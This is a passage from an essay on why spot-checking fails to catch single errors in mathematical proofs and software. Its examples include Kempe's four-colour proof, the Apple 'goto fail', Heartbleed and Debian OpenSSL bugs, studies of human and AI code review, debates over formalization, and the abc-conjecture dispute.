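Voevodsky later remarked that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Readers who check only suspicious steps may therefore overlook a false lemma if a famous mathematician wrote it in a familiar style.

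### How the errors came to light

The five errors came to light in different ways:

| Argument | Time before someone found a problem | What exposed it | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colours | 11 years | A map on which one step fails | True, proved in 1976 |
| Baker, invariant regions | 46 years | A picture of a case that one step wrongly rules out | Still open in 2024 |
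| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | About 2 months | A referee's question about one passage | True, proof repaired in 1994 |
| Voevodsky, transfers | About 7 years | Going through every step for a lecture course | Lemma false, but a weaker one was enough |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, spaces | 7 years | A counterexample to the conclusion | False |

Granville believes that errors in important published results usually surface when someone uses the result and gets a false or suspicious answer, rather than when someone checks the details more carefully. He gives an example from his own work. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a breakthrough on small gaps between primes, but they had only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan developed the method further and found that it would prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16.

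They became suspicious because this was so close to the twin prime conjecture, which concerns pairs of primes that differ by 2. They traced the problem to one lemma and found a counterexample. The lemma worked in low dimensions but failed in high ones, much as Kempe's method works on small maps but fails on some larger ones. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version with János Pintz.

Baker's case shows that reuse can also spread an error. For decades, people adapted his argument and got results that seemed reasonable, so they had no reason to check it. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith found that their example disproves one theorem published in 2008, which had stood for about ten years. Reusing a result is a good test only if it leads to something that people can check or have reason to doubt.

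A counterexample to the conclusion can refute a proof of any length, even if nobody understands where the proof went wrong. But a counterexample exists only if the conclusion is false, and the proof's author may suspect that the counterexample is wrong instead, as Voevodsky did. An objection to a single step can also leave a dispute unsettled, as with Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. Heawood's map was especially convincing because it showed Kempe's own method failing, and anyone could follow the colours.

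An error can also stay hidden from most readers after someone has found it. In the early 2000s, Daniel Biss published a paper in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, with a mistake in Proposition 4.5 that invalidated its main result. According to Granville, Nikolai Mnev found the mistake and told Biss and other experts privately. After four years without a correction, Mnev made the mistake public because he worried that others would build on the work.

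None of the five errors in the table was found through formalization, which means turning an informal proof into one that a computer can check. But a sound proof checker would have rejected formal versions of Kempe's and Baker's proofs, because each depends on a claim that does not follow from the earlier steps. Kempe needed the map to still be validly coloured after both swaps, and Baker needed the image to stretch to infinity. After his own mistakes, Voevodsky no longer trusted himself with the details and began using a computer to check his proofs.

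## Software bugs of one line that passed code review

Sampling fails even on computer programs, where every line has an exact meaning, unlike a sentence in Kempe's paper. The vagueness of prose therefore can't be the only reason it fails. One bad line among hundreds of thousands can make a program insecure, just as one bad step can invalidate a conjunctive argument.

In code review, another programmer reads a proposed change before it goes into the program. Yet between 2006 and 2014, three tiny mistakes got into software that encrypts internet traffic, and each stayed there for more than a year.

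### Apple's extra line

When a phone connects to a secure website, the server signs a temporary key to prove that it owns the site's certificate. Apple's code for checking that signature looked roughly like this:

```
if (adding the key details to the hash fails)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (finishing the hash fails)
    goto fail;
check the signature
fail:
    return err;
```

"Goto fail" makes the program jump to the line marked "fail", which returns the error code stored in err. The first "goto fail" after each "if" runs only when something has gone wrong. In C, an "if" without braces controls only the next statement, so the program always runs the duplicate and skips the signature check, even though the duplicate's indentation makes it look conditional too. Nothing has gone wrong by then, so err still holds the code for "no error", and the phone accepts the signature.

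*Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley on the blog ImperialViolet, explains that an attacker could send a site's genuine certificate and sign with the wrong key, or not sign at all. The bug affected most software on iPhones and Macs, though not Chrome or Firefox. According to Wheeler's *The Apple goto fail vulnerability* (2014), it was absent from the last version of iOS 5 but present in iOS 6, released in September 2012. Apple fixed it on phones on 21 February 2014 and on Macs four days later. Its advisory, quoted in *goto fail* (2014), described the fix as "restoring missing validation steps", although those steps were already in the source code.

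It isn't publicly known who reviewed the change, or whether anyone did. Wheeler guesses that the extra line came from a botched merge of two programmers' work, and cites a report that someone found it by reading the code line by line. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014) that he had no idea whether the flaw was intentional, but that if he wanted to plant one, he would do it exactly this way. Langley, however, wrote on ImperialViolet that he strongly believed his own colleagues would have caught the line.

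### OpenSSL's missing check

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use for encryption. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, which the other sends back. The message includes a statement of its own length. In simplified form, OpenSSL did this:

```
n = the length stated in the message
copy n bytes into the reply, starting where the message starts
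send the reply
```

The code needed one more instruction before the copying, to discard any message whose stated length was greater than its real length. Without it, an attacker could send one byte and claim to have sent 65,535. The server would copy that byte and then the next 65,534 bytes of its own memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys.

This bug became known as Heartbleed. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that it initially affected 24–55% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites, including at least 44 of the top 100. OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012 and disclosed the bug on 7 April 2014.

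Robin Seggelmann wrote the code, and Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, added it to the library on New Year's Eve 2011. In The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), Seggelmann says that the developer who reviewed the code didn't notice the missing check either. According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), Neel Mehta and his team at Google found the bug more than two years later, on 21 March 2014, while reviewing the source code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 2 April with an automated testing tool.

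### Debian's deleted line

Debian is a version of Linux that includes its own edition of OpenSSL. In April 2006 a Debian user ran OpenSSL under Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for memory errors. As Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, recounts, Valgrind reported that the random number generator was using memory before the program had stored anything there. The generator worked roughly like this:

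```
add(data):
    mix data into the pool

generate(buffer):
    mix whatever is in buffer into the pool
    fill buffer with random bytes from the pool
```

The warning concerned the mixing line in "generate", which did use leftover memory. This was harmless, and removing the line would have been harmless too. But Debian's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, removed the line from both "generate" and "add". Financial Cryptography (2008) points out that it was the same line of code in a completely different context. The generator used the line in "add" to take in unpredictable data, and without it the function did nothing.

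Only the process ID still varied, a number the operating system gives each running program. On a standard Linux system it went no higher than 32,768. Each combination of machine type, key type and key length therefore had only about 32,768 possible keys, and an attacker could generate them all in advance. The bug lasted until May 2008, when Debian announced that one of its developers, Luciano Bello, had discovered the generator was predictable. It also affected Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian.

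Roeckx had asked OpenSSL's developers about the change before making it. One of them replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008) suggests that this developer, who was in effect reviewing the change, may have thought the question was about a private test version, not one for millions of machines.

Valgrind's warning was accurate, but the line it pointed to was correct, so for someone checking the code it was a false alarm. False alarms usually just waste time, but this one led a careful maintainer to create a serious bug.

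### Wrong lines and missing lines

A reviewer may read the whole finished program or only the latest change to it, which normally shows added and deleted lines. The three bugs look different in each:

| Bug | In the finished code | In the change |
|---|---|---|
| goto fail | An extra line | An added line, or a deleted "if" above it |
| Heartbleed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Debian | Nothing | Two deleted lines |

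A random sample of lines would probably miss Apple's duplicate line. OpenSSL had 429,699 lines in 2014, according to The Register. In a program of that size, a reader who checked 1,000 random lines would have a 0.23% chance of picking any particular line.

No sample of lines can include Heartbleed's missing check, because the check was never written. The sampling formula applies only if the flaw is one of the n items, so it doesn't apply here. A reader could examine all 429,699 lines, confirm that each one did what it appeared to do, and still miss the bug.

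A reader who spot-checks the line that copies n bytes could ask where n came from and whether anything had limited its size. But to judge that one line, the reader would have to go through every earlier place where the code might have checked n.

A reviewer can also look for omissions by working from a list of what the program ought to do. The published standard for heartbeat messages requires a computer to discard a message with a false length. A reviewer could pick rules from the standard at random and look for the code that enforces each one, and the sample could have included the rule that OpenSSL broke. This works only if someone has written a complete list, and an essay rarely comes with a separate list of everything it needs to establish.

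### What human reviewers notice

Experiments on code review suggest that Heartbleed's reviewer was not unusually careless. In one published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to examine a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

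These developers knew they were looking for security problems, but in everyday work, reviewers may not be thinking about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most didn't immediately mention security when they described what they look for.

In an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, researchers tested whether people could spot missing or faulty checks on a program's input, the kind of mistake behind Heartbleed. Participants reviewed code, answered a survey, and then reviewed the code again after a prompt. They did much better when the code suggested a familiar kind of attack. The prompt helped, but when the code didn't suggest such an attack, many still missed the problem. This suggests that reviewers recognise dangers they have seen before rather than working out what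 each input could do.

Checklists might help reviewers notice omissions, since they list what should be there. Studies of older, more formal code inspections found that they helped, but the evidence for them in modern code review is thinner. A checklist also has to contain the right item. With only a general reminder to "check all input", OpenSSL's reviewer would still have had to notice that one length was unchecked.

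Code review catches some vulnerabilities. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) analysed 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, about one in 650. But a record of reviews can't show how many vulnerable changes nobody noticed. Experiments that plant or trace known bugs are better for estimating that number, because the researchers know what the reviewers should have found.

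### What AI reviewers notice

Some tests of AI reviewers count how often they raise the same issues as human reviewers. On this measure, the tools in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), including Claude Code and Codex, found only about 40% of the issues. But human comments can be trivial or wrong, and human reviewers miss bugs too.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. They then asked AI reviewers to assess that change without telling them it contained a bug. On 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

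Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went into the program, and people discovered the other half only later. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The bugs that got past people were harder for the AI too, a mild form of correlated failure. About 18% of all the bugs got past both the human reviewers and the AI.

The AI reviewers usually looked in the right place. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug, 80.2% commented on that file, and only 56.2% identified the bug. Roughly four in ten of the reviews that opened the right file still missed the bug, so the main difficulty was recognizing the bug rather than finding the file. The experts who reused Baker's proof seem to have had the same difficulty.

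The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Visible bugs had about 2.6 times the odds of detection, after adjusting for other differences. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from a large company's private code, where detecting the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The indentation in Apple's code could mislead a person in much the same way.

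*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. The best systems found about a third of the bugs in 174 changes from 11 Python projects, where each change had one known bug. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of models and bugs. GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, found 33.7% of the bugs in this test when it could revise its own review. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it found 33.4% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change went in.

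False alarms are harder to count, because a comment that misses the known bug may still be right about something else. Pereira and colleagues counted a comment as useful if it found the known bug or made another valid suggestion. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that spot-checked the tool's comments would think well of it without learning that it missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs.

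These usefulness figures are rough. The three AI models that graded the comments agreed on which reviewers were better but gave different percentages, and human experts who labelled 60 of the comments often disagreed. An earlier version of the test, *CR-Bench* (2026), describes the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms that AI checkers of proofs face.

Giving AI reviews to people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to other parts of the code.

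### Running the program instead of reading it

Programmers can run a program on a chosen input and see whether it does the right thing, without reading the code or knowing which line might be wrong. The day after Apple released its fix, Langley announced on ImperialViolet that he had set up a web page whose server sent a correct certificate but signed with the wrong key. Any device that loaded the page had the bug.

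One visit was enough to expose the bug because the duplicate line changed the result for every bad signature that reached that part of the code. The one-line error showed up throughout the program's behaviour, a little like an error in a PCP. A test that sent OpenSSL a heartbeat message with a false length would have exposed Heartbleed just as quickly.

Neither project seems to have run such a test. Wheeler argues that programmers mostly test what happens when the input is correct, because that is what ordinary users complain about. Apple's code accepted good signatures, so testing it with only those would not have shown whether it rejected bad ones. He recommends "negative testing", which means giving a program every type of input it should refuse.

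Coverage tools show which lines the tests have run. Wheeler notes that one would have revealed that no test reached the lines after Apple's duplicated line. Some compilers, which turn source code into a form a computer can run, can also warn about lines that no input could reach. But the popular compiler GCC had dropped this warning years earlier while still accepting the option that used to turn it on, so programmers could believe the warning was still active.

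Coverage tools wouldn't have helped with Heartbleed. They list lines of code that the tests didn't run, so they couldn't list a check that was never written. Tests could run every line of OpenSSL without ever sending a message with a false length.

Fuzzing can find an omission like this one. A fuzzer sends a program many partly random inputs and watches for failures, usually crashes. Ordinary fuzzers missed Heartbleed because reading too much memory doesn't normally crash a program. They needed a second tool, such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads outside the memory set aside for the data. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined AddressSanitizer with the fuzzer american fuzzy lop and found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. Wheeler adds that the fuzzer had improved since 2014 and might not have found the bug as easily then.

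Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can follow a value such as n through the program and warn if a number supplied by an outsider determines how much memory the program reads. In principle, this covers every line and a vast range of inputs at once. But several leading commercial tools missed Heartbleed in their normal settings, because OpenSSL's code was too tangled for the shortcuts they use to finish in a reasonable time and limit false alarms. When someone tried CQual++, a less well-known free tool, after the disclosure, it detected the bug.

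All these methods check a program against a property it should have, such as "rejects every bad signature" or "never reads beyond the message". They work because a computer can run the code or follow its exact rules. Nobody can test an editorial by running it on a bad input. The nearest equivalent for a proof is to try its method on an example, as Heawood did with his map, and even that requires a method precise enough to follow step by step.

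Testing has limits even for code. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and Wheeler calculates that trying them all on one processor would take about 13.5 sextillion years. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs, so they can miss a bug that affects one in a trillion, much as a reader can miss a single bad line. Someone also has to know the right output for each test, unless an independently written version of the program can supply it.

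Most importantly, the tester has to choose the right property to test. Debian's weakened generator didn't crash, and its keys worked normally. Valgrind had checked whether OpenSSL used memory before storing anything in it, and the deletion passed that check but made the keys guessable. A better test would have compared keys from different machines of the same kind. If every process ID was equally likely, 214 keys of one type and length would have had an even chance of including an identical pair.

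## What makes a single step valid

Every line of OpenSSL had an exact meaning, so once engineers pointed out the missing length check, nobody could dispute that it was missing. In a prose argument, two careful readers can study the same step and disagree about whether it contains an error. Such disagreement can make the odds of catching a flaw hard to define, because they depend on a checker's sensitivity, which makes sense only if there is a fact about which steps are flawed.

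### Matching a rule

Local validity is the correctness of one step, judged from that step and the premises it cites. In a formal proof, a step is locally valid if it matches one of finitely many rules applied to the lines it cites. The list can be very short. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who wrote in 1935 that all the steps of a proof reduce to combinations of two rules:

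- **Inference:** from p and "if p then q", write q.
- **Replacement:** from a statement that holds for every x, write the same statement with some particular thing in place of x.

Here is the earlier argument that 12 is even, with each rule written out:

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If x is a multiple of 4, then x is even | Premise |
| 2 | 12 is a multiple of 4 | Premise |
| 3 | If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even | Replacement in line 1 |
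| 4 | 12 is even | Inference from lines 2 and 3 |

To check line 4, a program confirms that line 3 has the form "if p then q", that line 2 is p and that line 4 is q. If line 4 cited lines 1 and 2 instead, the program would reject it, because neither rule derives line 4 from those lines in one step. If we changed 12 to 7 throughout, line 2 and the conclusion would be false, but the program would still accept every step because local validity concerns only the move from premises to conclusion.

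Any two correct checkers must give the same verdict on a formal step. A large recent example is the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, that Levent Alpöge found with the AI model Claude and announced in November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through two kernels, the programs that apply the rules. Lean's own kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

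Kernels can have bugs, and *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) mentions one in Lean's kernel that affected its soundness. But if two kernels disagreed, the rules would show which was wrong. Informal proofs have no such rules to settle a disagreement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

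### What prose leaves out

The step "Priya is a barrister in England, so she has a law degree" matches no rule of inference until the reader adds a premise. If the reader adds "every English barrister has a law degree", the step is valid but the premise is false, because graduates in other subjects can take a conversion course. If the reader adds "most English barristers have a law degree", the premise is more plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that Priya probably has one. One reader may therefore call the step invalid while another calls it valid with a false premise.

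A reader can make any step valid by adding the premise "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion". This works even for terrible arguments, so someone has to check the added premises too. Baker's proof relied on an unstated premise, that the region H doesn't curl around and cross the segment a second time. Readers who supplied it without noticing saw nothing wrong with the proof.

Prose also leaves gaps, and how large a gap is acceptable depends on who is reading. A number theorist might accept in one step that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 whenever p is a prime greater than 3. Another reader might want four:

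1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8.
3. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3. It isn't p, so the product is also a multiple of 3.
4. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 24.

A beginner might want reasons within each of these. The earlier sampling formula assumes an argument has a definite number of steps, n, but here n could be 1, 4 or 20. Readers who divide the text differently will draw different samples and may disagree about whether a sampled step needs more support.

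Words can also change meaning between steps. Suppose a trial of 50,000 people finds that a drug has a significant effect on blood pressure. Doctors should tell patients about any drug with a significant effect on blood pressure, so they should tell patients about this one. In the first sentence, "significant" means that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but in the second it means that the effect is large enough to matter. A trial this large can easily detect a drop too small to affect anyone's health. A formal language avoids this problem by giving each symbol one definition. The mathematician Yuri Manin thought that, apart from outright mistakes, the hardest part of checking a proof is usually working out what the author means, because the definitions are inadequate.

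Other steps hold only "other things being equal". For example, a café raises its prices, and higher prices reduce sales, so its sales will fall. That inference is reasonable unless we also know that the only other café in town closed the same week. In a formal proof, adding a premise can't make a valid step invalid. But the café step can fail because of a fact stated elsewhere in the argument or not stated at all, so a reader who checks only the step and its cited premises can't be sure that it holds.

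### Achilles and the Tortoise

It might seem that an author could solve these problems by writing out every premise. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", which appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895, shows why this isn't enough. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument about a triangle:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
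- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he has to accept Z. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise writes C down and asks why he has to accept Z now. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise accepts that as well, and the list of premises keeps growing without him ever accepting Z.

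Achilles keeps adding premises, but he needs a rule that lets the Tortoise write down a conclusion. Mac Lane's inference rule is the move the Tortoise refuses to make. In a proof checker, the rule is part of the code that runs. If a programmer deleted the rule from the code and added it to the list of premises, the program would have no way to use the new premise.

Readers can accept all of a step's premises and still disagree about whether its conclusion follows. This is rarely a problem when the step infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q", because almost everyone accepts that inference. It matters more for steps such as "this theory explains the data best, so it is probably true". An author can list every observation and every rival theory, and readers may agree with the whole list but still disagree about the conclusion. Adding premises won't settle the disagreement, because the readers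 don't share a rule for getting from the premises to the conclusion.

### Does a good informal proof point to a formal one?

Mathematicians rarely write out their rules of inference, yet they usually agree about which proofs are correct. On the standard view, they agree because a good informal proof corresponds to a formal one. If so, an informal step might be definitely valid or invalid even when its readers disagree.

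As Hamami states the view, a proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Mac Lane called an ordinary proof a sketch with enough detail for such a translation. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who wrote under a shared name, thought the translation would take only patience. Hamami points out that this view describes what a rigorous proof ought to be like, and that its defenders must also claim that a routine translation exists whenever mathematicians judge a proof to be rigorous.

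Jody Azzouni defends a looser version, in which a proof convinces mathematicians that a formal derivation exists without necessarily spelling it out. This would explain why mathematicians in different places accept the same proofs. Avigad, who also describes strategies for keeping long proofs reliable, holds that a correct informal proof can become a formal derivation "with enough work".

Critics of the standard view doubt that formal proofs explain what makes informal ones good. Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. He also argued that formalization breaks the link between a proof and its subject, leaving only symbols to rearrange. A defender can agree that proofs have these other uses and still say that a proof justifies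 its theorem by indicating that a formal proof exists. Avigad adds that the qualities that make a proof understandable may also help people recognise that it has a formal version.

Fenner Tanswell objects that one informal proof can have many formal versions, sometimes in different systems, so it can't simply indicate a particular one. For example, a popular puzzle is to show that, given any two potatoes, you can always draw a loop on each so that the two loops have the same size and shape. If you imagine pushing one potato partly into the other, the loop where their skins cross lies on both. The argument is convincing, but someone who formalizes it has to decide what counts as a potato's surface and how to rule out skins that merely touch. Different choices give different formal proofs. Avigad thinks this supports his view, since a proof with many formal versions gives readers more ways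 to be right that one exists.

Brendan Larvor poses a dilemma for the standard view. If an informal proof is just a string of symbols with parts missing, the view is trivial. If the proof has meaning beyond the symbols, turning it into a formal proof is a creative act, and the formal version may lose some of what the original achieved. Avigad could accept the second option. According to Weatherall and Wolfson's *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), he prefers a weaker word than "translated" because producing the formal version may involve filling gaps and correcting errors.

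I think this reply successfully defends the standard view but makes it less useful to a spot-checker. If whoever formalizes an argument may correct its errors, a formal proof doesn't show that every step of the original was valid. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a formal proof, but Wiles's 1993 manuscript had a gap.

That formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also good evidence about the wider dispute. An Anthropic model completed it in September 2026 after 11 days of work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. The 13 million lines amount to about 100,000 for each of the original 129 pages, though many of them prove results that the original paper only cited. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains that the model followed a 1995 exposition of the proof by Wiles and Taylor. The theorem was the last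 of 100 on a well-known list of formalization challenges. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, also lists formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls.

These successes support the claim that accepted proofs usually have formal counterparts more than the idea that the translation is routine. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. The overall strategy was the same, but some intermediate results covered only the special curves needed for Fermat's theorem, and others used different definitions. None of the differences revealed a mathematical error in the papers or the code. As Tanswell would roughly expect, a formal proof can establish the same theorem without matching the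 original step for step.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, that is, to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. The claim that it isn't sufficient is easier to accept, because a formally correct proof can establish something nobody cares about or be too hard for anyone to learn from. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof for human readers had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

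To support the "not necessary" half, they could point to flawed proofs that taught people something, such as Kempe's, whose method Heawood reused. But they expect the objection that a seriously flawed argument isn't really a proof. They also don't look for an accepted proof that nobody could formalize, because they doubt one exists. If existing formal systems couldn't express a proof, logicians could try to design a new system that could.

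Weatherall and Wolfson mainly argue that no single formal system can be the test of whether a step is valid. Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, but he had to use a principle that those axioms can't prove. Mathematicians still value his proof. In the early twentieth century, some mathematicians wanted to ban proofs that show something exists without showing how to construct it, but most others kept using them because they led to good mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that formal systems match good informal proofs because logicians designed them to. On this view, mathematicians' confidence in a proof comes from the work of creating, refining and checking it, and the text alone shows little of that work.

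A defender of the standard view can answer that this changes the subject from whether a proof justifies its theorem to whether it is valuable. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that some versions of the standard view are compatible with theirs. I think the defender is right if the question is whether a conclusion follows, since Kempe's argument was fruitful even though its last step was invalid. But Weatherall and Wolfson's point about the text matters for spot-checking, because a reader who samples twenty steps usually sees none of the seminars, questions and failed attempts that made experts trust the proof.

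### When competent judges disagree

Hamami concludes that the standard view survives most objections but depends on how mathematicians judge proofs, which researchers can study. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof.

The argument was meant to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x, plus a constant. The usual formula for integrating x^k divides by k + 1, so it fails when k = −1. For other values of k, we can choose the constant so that the integral is

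(x^(k+1) − 1) / (k + 1).

For k ≠ −1 and x > 0, the integral of t^k from t = 1 to t = x is (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1). As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x. At x = 2 and k = −0.99, for example, it is about 0.696, and ln 2 is about 0.693. An informal argument might therefore take ln x to be the integral of 1/t from 1 to x. This is true, but the argument assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. The two are equal here but not for some other functions.

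About a quarter of the mathematicians called the argument valid, and the rest called it invalid. At those rates, two mathematicians chosen at random would disagree nearly 40% of the time. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most didn't change their minds. Many apparently thought the gap was acceptable, so oversight alone doesn't explain why they accepted the argument.

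One argument can't show how often mathematicians disagree, especially if its main gap is borderline. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but overwhelmingly accepted the more typical proofs. Disagreement seems concentrated in unusual methods and borderline gaps. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid, though, since experts accepted Baker's proof for decades.

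People who label AI reasoning have similar trouble. REVEAL, a dataset that Jacovi and colleagues published in 2024, breaks AI answers to general-knowledge questions into steps. Annotators judged whether each step was relevant, whether a source supported it and whether it followed from earlier steps. The researchers put the cases with low agreement in a separate set. For ProcessBench, a dataset of 3,400 cases also from 2024, experts looked for the first error in AI solutions to mathematics problems. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more did so if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded the solution if no three experts gave the same answer.

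It is sensible to leave questions that experts can't answer out of a test, because a model can't fairly lose marks on them. But this also removes many of the steps whose validity is unclear. A checker that scores 90% on the remaining cases may do worse on an ordinary argument, and some steps may have no agreed answer.

Whether a step is labeled valid also depends on the instructions graders receive. Pandit and colleagues' graders, for instance, could mark a locally valid step wrong because it relied on an earlier error.

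### Corollary 3.12

Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture is an extreme case, because experts know roughly where the disputed step is and have argued about it for years. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factors and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but not always. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is, roughly, that the product is rarely much smaller than c.

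In August 2012, Mochizuki released four papers that develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The dispute centres on the third paper, where he derives Corollary 3.12, an inequality, from Theorem 3.11. According to nLab, an online mathematics wiki, the abc conjecture follows if the corollary is true.

*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes the end of the argument, which has a simple form. The height of an elliptic curve is a number that measures how complicated the curve is. Suppose we could show that a height h and N times that height differ by at most some small amount E. Then, by algebra that nobody disputes, (N − 1)h is at most E, so h is at most E/(N − 1). For instance, if N is 10 and E is 18, h can't be more than 2.

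The difficulty is showing that h and N × h are that close. Mochizuki compares two copies of a number system through a link that preserves multiplication but not addition. Squaring is a simple example, since (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25, while 2² + 3² is 13. To compare heights across the link, he needs a common way to measure both copies that loses only a little accuracy, and he says his theory provides one.

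In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that a key step in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture does not follow. They simplified his theory by treating its separate copies of the same mathematical objects as identical, and found that comparing them consistently no longer gave a useful bound. Mochizuki replied that their simplification removed the distinctions on which his proof depends. Critics answer that nobody has explained clearly how those distinctions would change the result.

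The dispute continued after the papers appeared in March 2021 in a journal of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, where Mochizuki works. In *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, Fesenko defends the choice of journal. He says specially appointed editors made the decision, and that 90% of the experts in anabelian geometry, the field behind much of the theory, are based in Japan. The nLab page, by contrast, treats the proof as one that Scholze and Stix have shown to be incorrect.

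Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that both sides are wrong. The proof needs many different versions of a certain structure, and Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly established that there is more than one. In his view, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that different versions couldn't exist. Joshi therefore places the flaw in Theorem 3.11 itself, earlier in the proof than Scholze and Stix do.

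Both Mochizuki and an independent group are now trying to use Lean. In April 2026 Mochizuki wrote that the logic of the disputed part was simple and that formal code would protect it from misinterpretation. To write the code, his group split the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in two, with a new intermediate result that they call 3.11.5. They had "skeletal" code, not yet ready for release, for only the second part, from 3.11.5 to the corollary. Even if Lean accepts it, critics can still ask whether 3.11.5 follows from Theorem 3.11, and whether that theorem is true.

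Project LANA, an independent group, began preparing in 2023 and gave an interim report on 17 July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of the group's members still find the move from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 unclear. The IUT papers don't clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent", which is supposed to mean that they are obviously the same. The group has suspended judgment because it can't yet tell whether the proof has a mathematical gap or its members don't understand the theory deeply enough.

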